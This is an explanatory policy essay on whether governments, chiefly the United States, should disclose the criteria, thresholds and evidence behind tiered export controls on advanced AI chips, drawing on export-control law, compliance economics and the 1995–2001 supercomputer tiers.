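# Should governments publish the criteria for tiered access to advanced computing chips?

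## What a tiered chip regime decides and what it can disclose

A tiered chip regime is a system of export controls in which a government sorts foreign countries into groups and gives each group easier or harder access to advanced computing chips. The United States runs the most important one. US officials have to judge how likely a country's traders are to pass chips on to a forbidden buyer, how secure its data centres are, and how closely its government's interests align with those of the United States. They publish some of these judgements and withhold others. How much of their reasoning they should disclose to the countries they sort, and to everyone else, is an open policy question.

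The regime exists because AI developers need compute, the processing power used to train and run models. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips working together in a data centre, so a company without the chips must rent them or settle for a weaker model. US officials treat access to these chips as a security matter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls on commercial and dual-use goods, named five countries as diversion risks in its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). In the rule, officials said they fear that an adversary could use models trained on enough American chips to spy on and disrupt computer networks, steal algorithms, spread disinformation and develop better weapons, including weapons of mass destruction. But banks, universities and hospitals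 want the same chips for ordinary reasons, so a low placement also has an economic cost.

The United States can ration advanced chips because only a few companies design and make them. American companies, Nvidia above all, design most of the leading chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, using machines and software that come partly from the United States. The United States Studies Centre's *The US AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes chips and the equipment for making them as the chokepoints that the US could control most. That control is incomplete because Huawei, in China, makes rival AI chips.

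### Licences, re-exports and review policies

An export licence is a government's permission for a particular sale or set of sales. Where the rules require a licence, shipping without one is an offence. US rules also cover re-exports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers between parties within a foreign country.

The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods that never enter the United States. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions on AI Technologies* (2025) explains that BIS can use the rule to regulate a foreign-made item if certain American technology, software or equipment went into its production. A chip made in Taiwan and sold by a dealer in a second country to a buyer in a third may therefore need American permission. The version for advanced chips applies to destinations worldwide, and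 BIS kept that scope in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

Where a licence is required, how hard it is to get chips depends on the review policy, which is the starting point from which officials read an application. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason against it. Under case-by-case review, they start from neither answer. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant can persuade them otherwise, and a policy of denial leaves the applicant even less room to do so. One regime can use several of these policies at once. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced, combined a presumption of approval for favoured countries, approval up to a cap and denial beyond it for most of the world, and a presumption of denial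 for countries under US arms embargoes.

A licence review policy affects whether companies apply at all. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China of the Nvidia H200 and comparable or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on certain conditions. The bureau expected 100 more licence applications a year as a result, because companies are more likely to apply when they do not expect a refusal.

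### Five layers of disclosure

A government that sorts countries into tiers could publish five things. The list gives the countries in each tier and the conditions they face. The criteria are the considerations that determine a country's tier, such as the risk of diversion, meaning the movement of chips from an approved buyer or country to a forbidden one. The thresholds set how much of each consideration is enough for a given tier. The evidence is the facts about a particular country that officials measured against the thresholds. The exit path is the steps by which a country can move up, including who decides and when.

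If a hypothetical country, Lorvia, appears on a published list of countries whose buyers need licences, its trade minister knows what Lorvian buyers must do. The minister doesn't know whether Lorvia was listed because of its busy container port, the Chinese equipment in its mobile networks or a tariff dispute. If Washington says the port is the reason, the minister still doesn't know how many missing shipments are too many. Given a limit of, say, five a year, Lorvia would want to know which five shipments were counted, because its customs service has records of only two and suspects the others were mislabelled printers. Even if Washington shares the shipping records and Lorvia prosecutes the dealers, Washington has not yet committed to taking prosecutions into account or named an office to review the placement.

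The list was public and complete from the first day, but it didn't settle any of this. Lorvia could compare itself with its neighbours and guess what the problem was, but a wrong guess might lead it to tear out its telephone masts when the problem was the port.

A real document shows how uneven disclosure can be even within one table. American export rules refer to sets of countries by Country Groups, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* sets out in full. Anyone can also look a country up with an online tool, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Interactive Country Groups*. The first layer, in other words, is entirely open. The second is patchy:

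- Groups A:1 to A:4 bear the names of four international export-control arrangements, the Nuclear Suppliers Group among them. A reader can infer the criterion (membership) and roughly the exit path (join). Even so, the footnotes leave out some members, such as Malta, Russia and Ukraine in the case of the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use goods, without a reason.
- Groups A:5 and A:6 have no heading at all.
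- Groups D:1 to D:4 have headings that name a worry, such as "National Security" or "Missile Technology", with nothing on how much worry is enough.
- Group D:5, the arms-embargoed countries, China among them, follows a State Department list, and where the two differ the State Department's prevails. A country that wants to leave D:5 has to take its case there and not to Commerce.

In June 2026, *§ 742.6 Regional stability* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, required licences for a less powerful class of advanced chips going to destinations in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, but exempted any that were also in A:5 or A:6. A:5 and A:6 have no headings, so membership in a group with no stated criterion could decide whether a country's buyers needed a licence.

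Thresholds for chips are much easier to find in US rules than thresholds for countries. The January 2026 policy for China applies to chips whose total processing performance (TPP), the regulatory measure of a chip's computing power, is less than 21,000, a figure an engineer can check. By contrast, one of the case-by-case tests in § 742.6 is whether an export could add to a country's military capabilities in a way that would "alter or destabilize a region's military balance". This test has no threshold, and it may be impossible to write one.

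The United States Studies Centre notes that think tanks including RAND and the Carnegie Endowment have proposed transparent mechanisms for countries to move up a tier, based on demonstrated compliance, technical safeguards and alignment with US strategic interests. Even if these criteria were published, US officials would keep a good deal of discretion, because a country can prove that it has installed a safeguard but officials would still judge whether it is sufficiently aligned.

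### What the law already requires

The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires US agencies to publish a proposed rule, take comments on it and explain the final version, except to the extent that the rule involves a military or foreign affairs function. Chip controls would have a good claim to that exemption, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not need it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (U.S. Code § 4821) exempts nearly all export-control work from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on both rulemaking and court review. Opponents of a rule can dispute in court whether it really involves foreign affairs, but the 2018 exemption does not depend on that question. BIS relied on the 2018 exemption in January 2026. BIS may still ask for comments, as it did in November 2026, for 60 days starting on the day the rule took effect.

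Congress exempted these rules from § 553 of title 5, which contains the duty to state a rule's basis and purpose, but not from § 552, which requires agencies to publish rules of general application in the Federal Register. So BIS must publish a general licence requirement for a named country, but no general procedural law makes it publish its reasons for naming that country. BIS can also bind a single exporter by private letter, in which case even the requirement may not be made public. In practice BIS does publish explanations with its rules, at whatever length it chooses, but the 2018 Act guarantees an account of a rule's "intent and rationale" only to two committees of Congress.

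Evidence, by contrast, is confidential by default. The confidentiality clause of the 2018 Act requires officials to withhold information they obtain in connection with licence applications, enforcement and other export-control work, unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that releasing it is in the national interest. Its text in the U.S. Code covers the application, the licence, the decision on it, evidence from investigations, and information obtained or supplied under international agreements.

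Much of this protects business. In an appeals-court case under an earlier export statute, reproduced on Justia, the Commerce Department refused to name licence holders partly because the names, combined with other information, could reveal competitively significant facts. The clause does not obviously cover the criteria for sorting countries, which the government wrote itself rather than received from applicants. But it would cover most of the shipping records and investigation files used to support a finding about Lorvia.

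Under case-by-case review, two countries can be subject to the same published wording while officials approve nearly every application for one and hardly any for the other. Because the decisions are confidential, the public would not see that the two countries are in effect in different tiers.

Applicants have somewhat better rights. The U.S. Code's *§ 4815. Licensing* requires the government to be open with them about the status of an application and the reason for a denial. But the applicant is usually the exporter, so a foreign buyer learns only what the exporter passes on, and the buyer's government has no right to the reason. There may also be no single reason to pass on, because several departments may have contributed to the refusal. Bureau of Industry and Security procedures, for example, give the Defense Department a particular interest in goods under national-security and regional-stability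 controls, which include advanced chips.

Congress can see nearly everything. The confidentiality clause cannot be used to withhold information from it, although a committee may release confidential material only if the full committee decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. An August 2025 amendment requires a report to two committees giving the applicant, end user, estimated value and decision for individual licence applications. The report covers only companies in D:5 countries that are already on one of two US restrictive lists, so it leaves out the middle-tier countries, whose placement is most open to dispute.

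Article X of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) also requires members of the World Trade Organization to publish promptly their laws, regulations and administrative rulings of general application, including those that restrict exports, and to administer them in a uniform, impartial and reasonable way. The publication duty covers the list and any criteria or thresholds written into a regulation, but not the reasoning behind the regulation. It also does not ordinarily cover a decision on one company's licence, because such a decision is not usually a ruling of general application.

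WTO members can withhold even this much under two GATT provisions. Article X does not require them to disclose confidential information if doing so would impede law enforcement, harm the public interest or prejudice the legitimate commercial interests of particular firms. Article XXI, the security exception, is broader. It lets a member withhold any information whose disclosure "it considers" contrary to its essential security interests. Another part of Article XXI allows members to take action they consider necessary to protect those interests in certain circumstances, such as an emergency in international relations. In 2019 a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that it could review whether such circumstances existed. The United States has long maintained that each member judges this for itself. If a state invoked Article X to demand the file on its own tier placement,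 the government that placed it there would probably invoke Article XXI. I know of no chip case that has tested this.

### Who can use each layer

Exporters rely on the list, the chip thresholds and the review policy, and they suffer when any of these is unclear. After BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, companies were unsure whether an older licence requirement still applied to sales to the foreign operations of firms headquartered in D:5 countries, because the abandoned rule had moved that requirement to another part of the regulations. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed in guidance a year later that it did. Exporters have less use for the criteria behind a country's placement, except to predict the next change. Evidence about particular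 dealers is more useful to them, because a seller who knows which Lorvian firms lost shipments can stop supplying those firms.

A state gains most from disclosure of the criteria, thresholds and exit path, because only a government can pass a customs law or join an export-control arrangement. It also needs the evidence if it intends to contest its placement or prosecute anyone.

Companies inside that state are in a weaker position because they bear much of the cost but cannot change its placement themselves. Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026) reports that when the November 2026 rule came out, Singapore's ministries consulted affected companies about the impact and separately raised the scope of the controls with US authorities. The companies also have different needs. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt from the new licence requirement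 if the reporting conditions are met, so the published rule gives them most of what they need. A locally owned competitor would want to see any evidence about itself and have a way to get out of the restrictions on its own, whatever happens to its country.

Voters, journalists and researchers, in the United States and abroad, can use published criteria to check whether officials apply them evenly. If the government says it restricts countries because of diversion but leaves out one with a large smuggling trade, they can ask why. To check this, they also need at least some totals of approvals and refusals by country, which the government can publish without exposing any one firm's business. But a published threshold or piece of evidence that helps Lorvia's customs service find diverted chips may also help a smuggler avoid the next inspection.

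## When hidden criteria deter and when they do not

A dealer who knows that inspectors open every tenth crate can plan around that number, as can a government that knows the United States tolerates five missing shipments a year. Officials who keep such numbers secret hope that uncertainty will keep everyone well within the limits. Whether it does depends largely on what dealers and governments stand to lose and whether they believe good conduct will help them.

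### The case for silence

People who know exactly where a limit is may go right up to it. If Lorvia's customs service knows that five missing shipments a year are acceptable, it has little reason to chase the fourth. Tax agencies worry about this too. *Can Transparency Hurt?* (Tan and Yim, 2011) describes how the US Internal Revenue Service publishes the share of returns it audits in each income class but keeps secret the formula that picks out suspicious returns. Its officials apparently worry that taxpayers would comply less if they knew the details.

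Evidence from Italy gives this fear some support. Under a scheme called the Sector Studies, the Italian revenue agency gave small firms and self-employed people software that calculated a presumed revenue from details of their business. Anyone who declared at least that much was exempt from the scheme's audits. Santoro and Fiorio (2011), in *Taxpayer behaviour when audit rules are known*, studied 23,000 manufacturing firms and found that taxpayers tended to report less when they knew the chance of an audit had fallen. Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori (2024), in *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance*, examined more than 26 million filings from 2007 to 2016 and found a spike in declarations right above the presumed figure. The spike was larger where other signs of tax evasion were stronger, so some of these taxpayers were probably declaring the minimum and hiding the rest.

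But a published target also leads some people to do more than they otherwise would. From 2011, Italy extended the protection for taxpayers who reached their target and promised closer attention to those who didn't. It introduced the change in some sectors before others. Firms that had declared more than the target and firms that had declared less both moved closer to it. Overall, reported revenues in the affected sectors rose by around 12% over six years, and reported gross profits rose by 16.2%. Di Gregorio and colleagues conclude that the disclosed rule worked better than a secret one, but they rely on a model for that comparison because they had no comparable firms under a secret rule. Italy also set a separate target for each business, whereas a single threshold for every country would be too demanding for some states and too lenient for others.

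Tan and Yim tested disclosure in a laboratory tax experiment. Participants in groups of eight received an income of either €25 or €10 and chose which to report. A high report cost €12.50 in tax and a low one €2.50, so a high earner saved €10 by lying, unless an audit caught the lie. Some participants knew only the average chance of an audit, while others knew how the chance varied with the number of suspicious reports. Compliance was 39% among those who knew only the average and 43% among the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The better-informed participants learned how the auditor spread its checks, but not what makes one return look more suspicious than another. The experiment is therefore reassuring about publishing inspection rates, but it is much weaker evidence that governments can safely publish the warning signs inspectors look for.

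Once a government publishes its indicators, a state may improve an indicator without changing the conduct it is meant to measure, for example by passing a customs law that nobody enforces. Secrecy prevents this only as long as the state can't guess the indicators. Officials can also choose indicators that are hard to fake, such as whether inspectors find the chips in the data centre where the buyer said they would be.

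Intelligence agencies have a stronger reason for secrecy. If Washington tells Lorvia which five shipments it counted, a dealer may work out which warehouse clerk reported them. Washington therefore has good reason to withhold the evidence, or to give the Lorvian government only a confidential summary. This rarely justifies withholding the criterion or the threshold, because saying that Washington counts confirmed diversions and allows five a year exposes no informant. The exception is a criterion so specific that it reveals what an agency can detect.

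Publishing reasons can also offend allies. A friendly government may object less to a low placement than to a public statement that its customs officers accept bribes. But the list already ranks allies in public, and if Washington gives no reason, Lorvia's newspapers will suggest their own, which may be worse. Officials can avoid much of the offence by publishing general criteria and telling each country its own finding in private. That won't help if they would be embarrassed to defend the real reason, such as gaining leverage in a trade negotiation.

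Finally, a government that publishes criteria may have to admit a country it doesn't want if that country meets them all. Officials can reserve some discretion to refuse, but the more they reserve, the less reason any country has to spend money on qualifying. If they would refuse Lorvia even with a perfect customs record, they are probably applying another criterion, and knowing about it would save Lorvia wasted effort.

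### What an unknown threshold does to effort

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes laws by whether their content is set before or after people act. A speed limit is a rule because lawmakers set it before anyone drives, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. Kaplow argues that when people can learn what a rule requires more easily than they can predict how a court will apply a standard, they are more likely to follow the rule. But rules also catch some harmless conduct and miss some harmful conduct. For example, five missing shipments might be trivial for a giant port and alarming for a small one.

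A hidden criterion gives people even less guidance than a standard does. A driver subject to a standard at least knows that the court will consider speed, whereas Lorvia may not know whether the US government is considering its port or its telephone masts.

The economics of uncertain standards explains why such doubt can push effort in either direction. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, worked out the mathematics, and they returned to the subject in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). Suppose a factory must choose how much to pollute before it knows where a court will set the legal limit. If the court finds the factory over the limit, the factory pays for all the harm it has caused. Let H be that harm and F the chance that the court finds against the factory. H′ and F′ are the amounts by which each rises when the factory pollutes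 slightly more. At the level of pollution that is best for society, the factory's gain from polluting slightly more is

(1 − F)H′ − F′H

The first term is the extra harm that the factory expects not to pay for, because the court may find it within the limit. The second is the cost of a higher chance of paying for all the harm. The factory pollutes too much if the first term is larger, and holds back more than it should if the second is larger. Calfee and Craswell show that either can happen even when the court is as likely to be too strict as too lenient.

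The effect of a hidden threshold depends on the penalty for a slight breach. If the factory pays only for the harm above the limit, the second term disappears, and uncertainty can lead only to too little restraint. Chip tiers are closer to the case where the factory pays for all the harm, because a country that just misses the threshold lands in the same tier as one that misses it by a wide margin. So a hidden threshold has some chance of making Lorvia put in extra effort. That chance depends on the size of the loss multiplied by how much one more unit of effort improves Lorvia's odds.

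### A worked example

Suppose Lorvia can put between 0 and 100 points of effort into enforcing chip controls, at a cost of 0.5 per point. If its effort falls short of Washington's threshold, Washington restricts Lorvia's access to chips, and Lorvia suffers a loss, L. Lorvia wants to minimize the expected total of cost and loss.

Washington first publishes a threshold of 60 points, which costs Lorvia 60 × 0.5 = 30 to reach. A smaller effort would cost something and still fail, and a larger one would cost more with no added benefit, so Lorvia either spends 30 or makes no effort and loses L. It chooses 60 points whether L is 60 or 36, since both exceed 30.

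Now Washington hides the threshold, and Lorvia knows only that it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 20 and 100, so the average is still 60. The first 20 points do not reduce Lorvia's chance of falling short, and each point after that reduces it by 1/80.

- If L is 60, each of those later points saves 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75 in expected loss and costs 0.5. Once past 20, Lorvia should therefore go all the way to 100. That costs 50, which is better than doing nothing and losing 60, so it chooses 100.
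- If L is 36, each point saves only 36 ÷ 80 = 0.45 and still costs 0.5. Lorvia does nothing and accepts the loss of 36.

Suppose next that Lorvia sees a 40% chance that Washington will restrict it whatever Lorvia does, perhaps over a tariff dispute, and that L is 60. Effort can now help only in the other 60% of cases. With the published threshold, Lorvia spends 30 and still expects to lose 0.4 × 60 = 24. The total of 54 is less than the 60 it would lose by doing nothing, so it still chooses 60 points. With the hidden threshold, each point past 20 saves 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, which is less than it costs. Full effort would bring the total to 50 + 24 = 74, so Lorvia does nothing.

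| Expected total for Lorvia | No effort | 60 points, published threshold | 100 points, hidden threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 60 | 60 | 30 | 50 |
| L = 36 | 36 | 30 | 50 |
| L = 60, with a 40% chance of restriction regardless | 60 | 54 | 74 |

With these costs, the hidden threshold produces effort only if L is above 50, while the published one does so if L is above 30. Distrust also discourages effort more when the threshold is hidden. If L is 60, Lorvia gives up on the hidden threshold once it thinks the chance of being restricted regardless is more than one in six, but it keeps working towards the published one until that chance reaches one in two. Where a hidden threshold would lead Lorvia to reach 100 points, Washington could get the same result by publishing a threshold of 100, since Lorvia would rather spend 50 than lose 60.

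The economist Edward Lazear reached a related conclusion in 2006. In *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance*, a set of slides on the Italian research, Di Gregorio and Paradisi (2022) summarise his conclusion that disclosure improves compliance when the penalty for misbehaviour is small and the monitors' budget is low. In those conditions, a small risk spread over everyone may deter nobody, and a government does better to make the risk clear in one place. For chip controls, a low placement becomes a smaller penalty as rival suppliers improve, so a hidden threshold that works today may stop working when Lorvia can buy good enough chips elsewhere.

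The model's largest omission is gaming. It assumes that effort is real and that Washington measures it correctly. If Lorvia could produce convincing paperwork at 0.1 per point, it would reach the published threshold for 6 without enforcing anything. A hidden criterion could prevent that if Lorvia didn't know which paperwork to produce.

The model also leaves out risk aversion, the willingness to accept a worse average outcome to avoid a gamble. Calfee and Craswell show that in their main model it strengthens the incentive to do more than the law requires. That strengthens the case for secrecy in general, but it wouldn't make the hidden threshold work here. When L is 36, doing nothing brings a certain loss of 36 and full effort a certain loss of 50, so a cautious Lorvia still does nothing. If there were some chance that no effort would be enough, a cautious state might choose full effort as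 insurance. With the 40% chance of restriction regardless of effort, caution discourages effort, even under the published threshold. Lorvia could spend 30 and still lose 60, for a total loss of 90, and a very cautious government might prefer the certain loss of 60.

The model also leaves out the harm that uncertainty does to the parties subject to it. In the first row of the table, secrecy raises Lorvia's bill from 30 to 50. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, harmless, and beneficial uncertainty in law*, find that greater legal uncertainty leaves even risk-neutral parties worse off if larger departures from the law make enforcement more likely or sanctions heavier. They argue that it is therefore no surprise that large, well-advised companies ask regulators to clarify vague standards and will accept less favourable rules as long as they are clear.

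### Why military ambiguity is a poor guide

Ambiguity can deter military attacks. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small power that may buy advanced weapons and a big power that may attack it. Some leaders of the big power are opportunists, who would attack the small power if they knew it was unarmed. If inspectors reveal everything, the small power has a strong reason to arm. If it can refuse inspections, doubt may be enough to deter the opportunists, and the small power can save the cost of the weapons. Under some conditions, this ambiguity leaves both powers better off, but opportunists sometimes attack a country that turns out to be armed.

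Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Saddam Hussein, who no longer had weapons of mass destruction in the late 1990s. He rejected a suggestion that Iraq remove all doubt about this, because he thought doing so would embolden his enemies to attack.

In this model the small power hides its own weapons, not a rule it wants others to follow. The big power only has to refrain from attacking, which it can do without knowing what is in the arsenal. But Lorvia has to build something specific and expensive, and it can't build the right thing without knowing what Washington wants. Doubt about the arsenal can also let the small power spend less on weapons, whereas Washington wants Lorvia to spend more on enforcement.

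The military logic fits chip smugglers better. A dealer who doesn't know which crates inspectors will open can respond by not smuggling, without further guidance. Washington could therefore publish what it expects of the Lorvian government while keeping the inspection schedule secret.

### Experiments on uncertain punishment

Baker, Harel and Kugler (2004), in *The Virtues of Uncertainty in Law*, found that uncertainty about punishment can deter strongly. They had 44 students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem play 27 rounds each. In each round, a student could keep 40 shekels (then about $8) or take another 30 and risk "being caught and required to pay a fine". Fines ranged from 35 to 70 shekels, and the chance of being caught ranged from 5% to 60%. At the end, a computer picked two rounds at random, and the students received or lost real money based on their choices in those rounds.

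The experimenters varied how much the students knew about the fine, which could be fixed, one of two amounts with even odds, or one of two amounts with unknown odds. They varied the chance of being caught in the same three ways, and tried each of the nine combinations at three levels of expected gain. Taking the extra money was always the better bet on average. When students knew both the fine and the chance of being caught, they took the extra money 75 out of 132 times. When they didn't know the odds on either, they took it 31 times.

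Most of the drop came before the experimenters hid any odds. Students took the risk 44 times when the fine and the chance of being caught each had two possible values with known, even odds, and the further effect of hiding those odds was only marginally significant. A government might therefore get much of the benefit from random inspections at a published average rate. Uncertainty deterred fewer students when the average gain was larger. With an average gain of 15 shekels, the number who took the risk fell from 24 to 4 of the 44 students as both odds became unknown. With 24 shekels, it fell only from 37 to 23, so more than half still took the risk. A smuggler with a large enough profit margin might do the same.

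Baker and colleagues call their conclusions tentative, and one of them had expected the opposite result. The sums were small, and the students had no superiors, voters or rival suppliers to think about. More importantly for chip tiers, every student knew which choice could lead to a fine. The experiment supports secrecy about penalties and inspections, but it didn't test secrecy about what counts as a violation.

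Feldman and Teichman (2009), in *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?*, compared uncertainty about the law itself with uncertainty about its enforcement. They gave several hundred students in Israel and the United States versions of one hypothetical scenario, all with the same expected sanction. The students were less likely to comply when the law was imprecise than when it was clear but its enforcement was uncertain. They were answering survey questions with no money at stake, and a finance ministry may not reason like a student. Still, this study is the closer match to a country that doesn't know what its tier depends on, and its result is evidence against hiding the criteria.

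### What to look for in a real case

A historian of a chip regime should first find out who didn't know the criteria. If American officials privately told Lorvia what to fix, any improvement is a response to that advice, even if the public never saw the criteria. Keeping the criteria from the public may spare an ally embarrassment, but it doesn't deter the ally by leaving it unsure what they are.

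The case for ambiguity would be stronger if Lorvia, without private guidance, tightened several kinds of control at once and diversion fell. But the restriction alone might have caused the fall, so the best comparison is with a similar country that faced an equally costly restriction and knew the reasons for it. The case would also be stronger if publishing a threshold led dealers to split their orders to stay just below it and total diversion then rose. Clustering below the threshold would not be enough evidence, because the Italian firms also clustered and reported more income overall.

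It would count against ambiguity if Lorvia's ministers spent their time asking for explanations, bargaining over unrelated matters or looking for another supplier, and began serious enforcement only after someone told them what was wanted. The evidence would be especially strong if Lorvia spent heavily on fixing the wrong problem, or if one neighbour cleaned up its ports and stayed in the low tier while another with a thriving smuggling trade moved up. The second case would give Lorvia good reason to think that effort makes no difference.

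Exporters' behaviour is easier to misread. Under vague rules, some will refuse lawful business because they can't tell what is unlawful, a response known as over-compliance. Their refusals show that ambiguity has changed their conduct. But if a Lorvian hospital can't buy chips while smugglers carry on as before, the ambiguity has deterred lawful trade without deterring smuggling.

A low count of smuggled chips is weak evidence of deterrence unless inspections were frequent enough to find smuggled chips. Poor detection also produces a low count, and if a government keeps both its criteria and its inspection totals secret, it is very hard for outsiders to tell which explanation is right.

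## The four computer tiers of 1995 to 2001

The United States sorted the world's countries into tiers for access to computing power almost thirty years before the AI Diffusion Rule. President Clinton announced four groups of countries on 6 October 1995, in the White House's *Export Controls on Computers*, and the Bureau of Export Administration, the forerunner of BIS, put the rules into force in January 1996. The rules covered exports of high-performance computers, which had both civilian and weapons uses, such as modelling car crashes and explosions.

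Whether a seller needed a licence depended on the buyer's country and on the machine's power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a measure of raw speed rather than of performance on a particular job. A home computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip had about 408 MTOPS, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office). The lowest limit for Tier 3, 2,000 MTOPS, was about the power of five such computers. The table gives the power above which a seller needed a licence.

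| Tier | Countries in 1996 | January 1996 | Announced July 1999 | Announced February 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan and Canada | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| 2 | 106, including South Korea and most of Latin America | 10,000 | 20,000 | 33,000 |
| 3, civilian buyers | 50, including China, Russia, India and Israel | 7,000 | 12,300 | 20,000 |
| 3, military and weapons-related buyers | The same 50 | 2,000 | 6,500 | 12,500 |
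| 4 | 7, including Iran, Iraq and North Korea | Near-total embargo | Near-total embargo | Near-total embargo |

The export control thresholds for computers rose in July 1999 and February 2000, as the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, reported at the time. In August 2000 the White House (2000) judged 28,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) a realistic level to enforce. According to a January 2001 fact sheet reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2001), the threshold above which sellers had to file a notice before exporting to Tier 3 rose to 85,000 MTOPS.

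### What officials published about placement

Anyone could read the list and the limits from the start. The White House also said it aimed to match the controls to the security or proliferation risk at each destination, but it didn't say how it had measured that risk. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) set out considerations for licence applications from military buyers in Tier 3, such as the importing country's role in weapons proliferation. These considerations helped exporters predict whether an application would be approved, but didn't explain why the country was in Tier 3.

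Officials had in fact assessed every country on six criteria. The earliest public list of them seems to be GAO's, from September 1998, almost three years after the announcement:

- evidence of weapons programmes or other activities of concern to US security
- membership of, or adherence to, non-proliferation and export-control arrangements
- an effective export-control system, and the associated risk of diversion
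- overall relations with the United States
- whether the United Nations had imposed sanctions
- the country's licensing history

Nothing in this list looks dangerous to publish, and it included no thresholds or weights. In early 1998, the Commerce Department had given only a short description of each tier in *High Performance Computers*, a chapter of its annual report on export controls. The chapter described Tier 2 countries as having "mixed (but generally low risk)" records, and Tier 3 countries as posing proliferation, diversion or other security risks.

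The criteria would have been hard to infer from the list. Somalia and Liberia were under UN arms embargoes, and Somalia had no functioning government to run export controls, yet officials put both in Tier 2. They put Andorra, a tiny principality between France and Spain, in Tier 3 with China and Russia. Andorra had not yet joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which might explain its placement, but neither had Brazil, which was in Tier 2. Officials may have expected no one in Somalia to order a supercomputer, which would be a sensible reason for its placement but was not one of the six criteria.

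The evidence on each country stayed almost entirely secret. It included a ranking of every country by the risk indicated by its proliferation record. *High Performance Computers*, a chapter in the 1999 report of a House select committee on China (the Cox Committee), disclosed that China was at the highest level of risk. GAO's auditors saw several classified charts and briefing slides, but the National Security Council refused to give them the data and analyses behind the final decision.

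Some of the missing reasoning may never have existed. GAO found that the government had not analysed the threat from selling these computers to countries of concern. A former Defense Department official said nobody had asked the department to do so. Officials also could not explain or document why they had set the limit for military buyers in Tier 3 at 2,000 MTOPS, even though the Stanford University study they relied on had concluded that machines of up to 4,000 or 5,000 MTOPS were already beyond control. The Defense Department replied that it had "considered" the risks, but it gave GAO no new documents to show how. If officials had been required to publish their reasons, they would at least have had to write them down before the rule took effect.

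Secrecy about individual buyers probably did more practical harm. The 1996 rule left American companies to decide whether a customer in Tier 3 was military or civilian, which determined whether they needed a licence. By June 1997 the Commerce Department had named only two customers of concern, which the Arms Control Association's *Congress Considers Tightening Export Controls for Supercomputers* identifies as Ben-Gurion University in Israel and Bharat Electronics in India. William Reinsch, the department's under secretary for export controls, told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that publishing more names often raised problems of intelligence sources and methods (*Proliferation and U.S. Export Controls*, 1997). The department named 13 more entities later in June.

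Seventeen American computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty and paid $8.5 million. A published list might not have prevented this. Private advice had worked without one for most of the companies, which Reinsch said had asked about the Russian customers, applied for licences and accepted a refusal.

### The conditions Congress set in 1997

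Concern about such sales led Congress to tighten the system in November 1997, against the wishes of the computer industry and the Clinton administration. The Wisconsin Project, the research group whose recommendation prompted the law, reprints the text in *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*. A company had to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. Commerce then had 24 hours to tell the Defense, Energy and State departments and the arms control agency. If any of the five objected in writing within ten days, the company needed a licence.

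According to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*, officials let most of 938 proposed exports to supposedly civilian buyers proceed without a licence. The law also required Commerce to check every such machine after delivery. The department had checked only 104 of the 390 exported in the 1998 fiscal year, and reported favourable results for all of them. Officials could confirm a computer's location much more easily than its use.

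Congress also slowed any loosening of the rules. The President had to send four congressional committees a justification and then wait 180 days before raising the notice level, or 120 days before removing a country from Tier 3. The justification had to be unclassified, though it could have a classified supplement. These requirements did not apply when he added a country to Tier 3 or left one there.

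In 2000, Clinton asked Congress to cut the waits for raising the limit and for changing a country's tier to one month each (White House, 2000). That October, Congress cut the first wait to 60 days but kept the second at 120, according to the amended text in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) moved Argentina from Tier 2 to Tier 1 on 13 October, the day the rule took effect, but Estonia, which was leaving Tier 3, had to wait until 28 December, 120 days after the President's report to Congress. As its general reason, the bureau cited a review, held every six months, of advances in microprocessors and the risks of exports to certain users and countries. This explains why a decision came that autumn, but Latvia, which had started in Tier 3 with Estonia, could not learn from it what to do next. The law required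 the President to send the congressional committees a fuller justification for Estonia's move, but did not require him to publish it.

The reasons for other countries' moves are easier to guess. Hungary, Poland, the Czech Republic and Brazil all started in Tier 2, but by February 2000 the White House (2000) listed them in Tier 1. The first three had joined NATO in March 1999, and Brazil had joined the NPT in 1998. Slovenia, not yet in NATO, stayed in Tier 2. This pattern fits the criteria on relations with Washington and on non-proliferation arrangements, but a government that acted on it would have been relying on a guess about why those countries moved.

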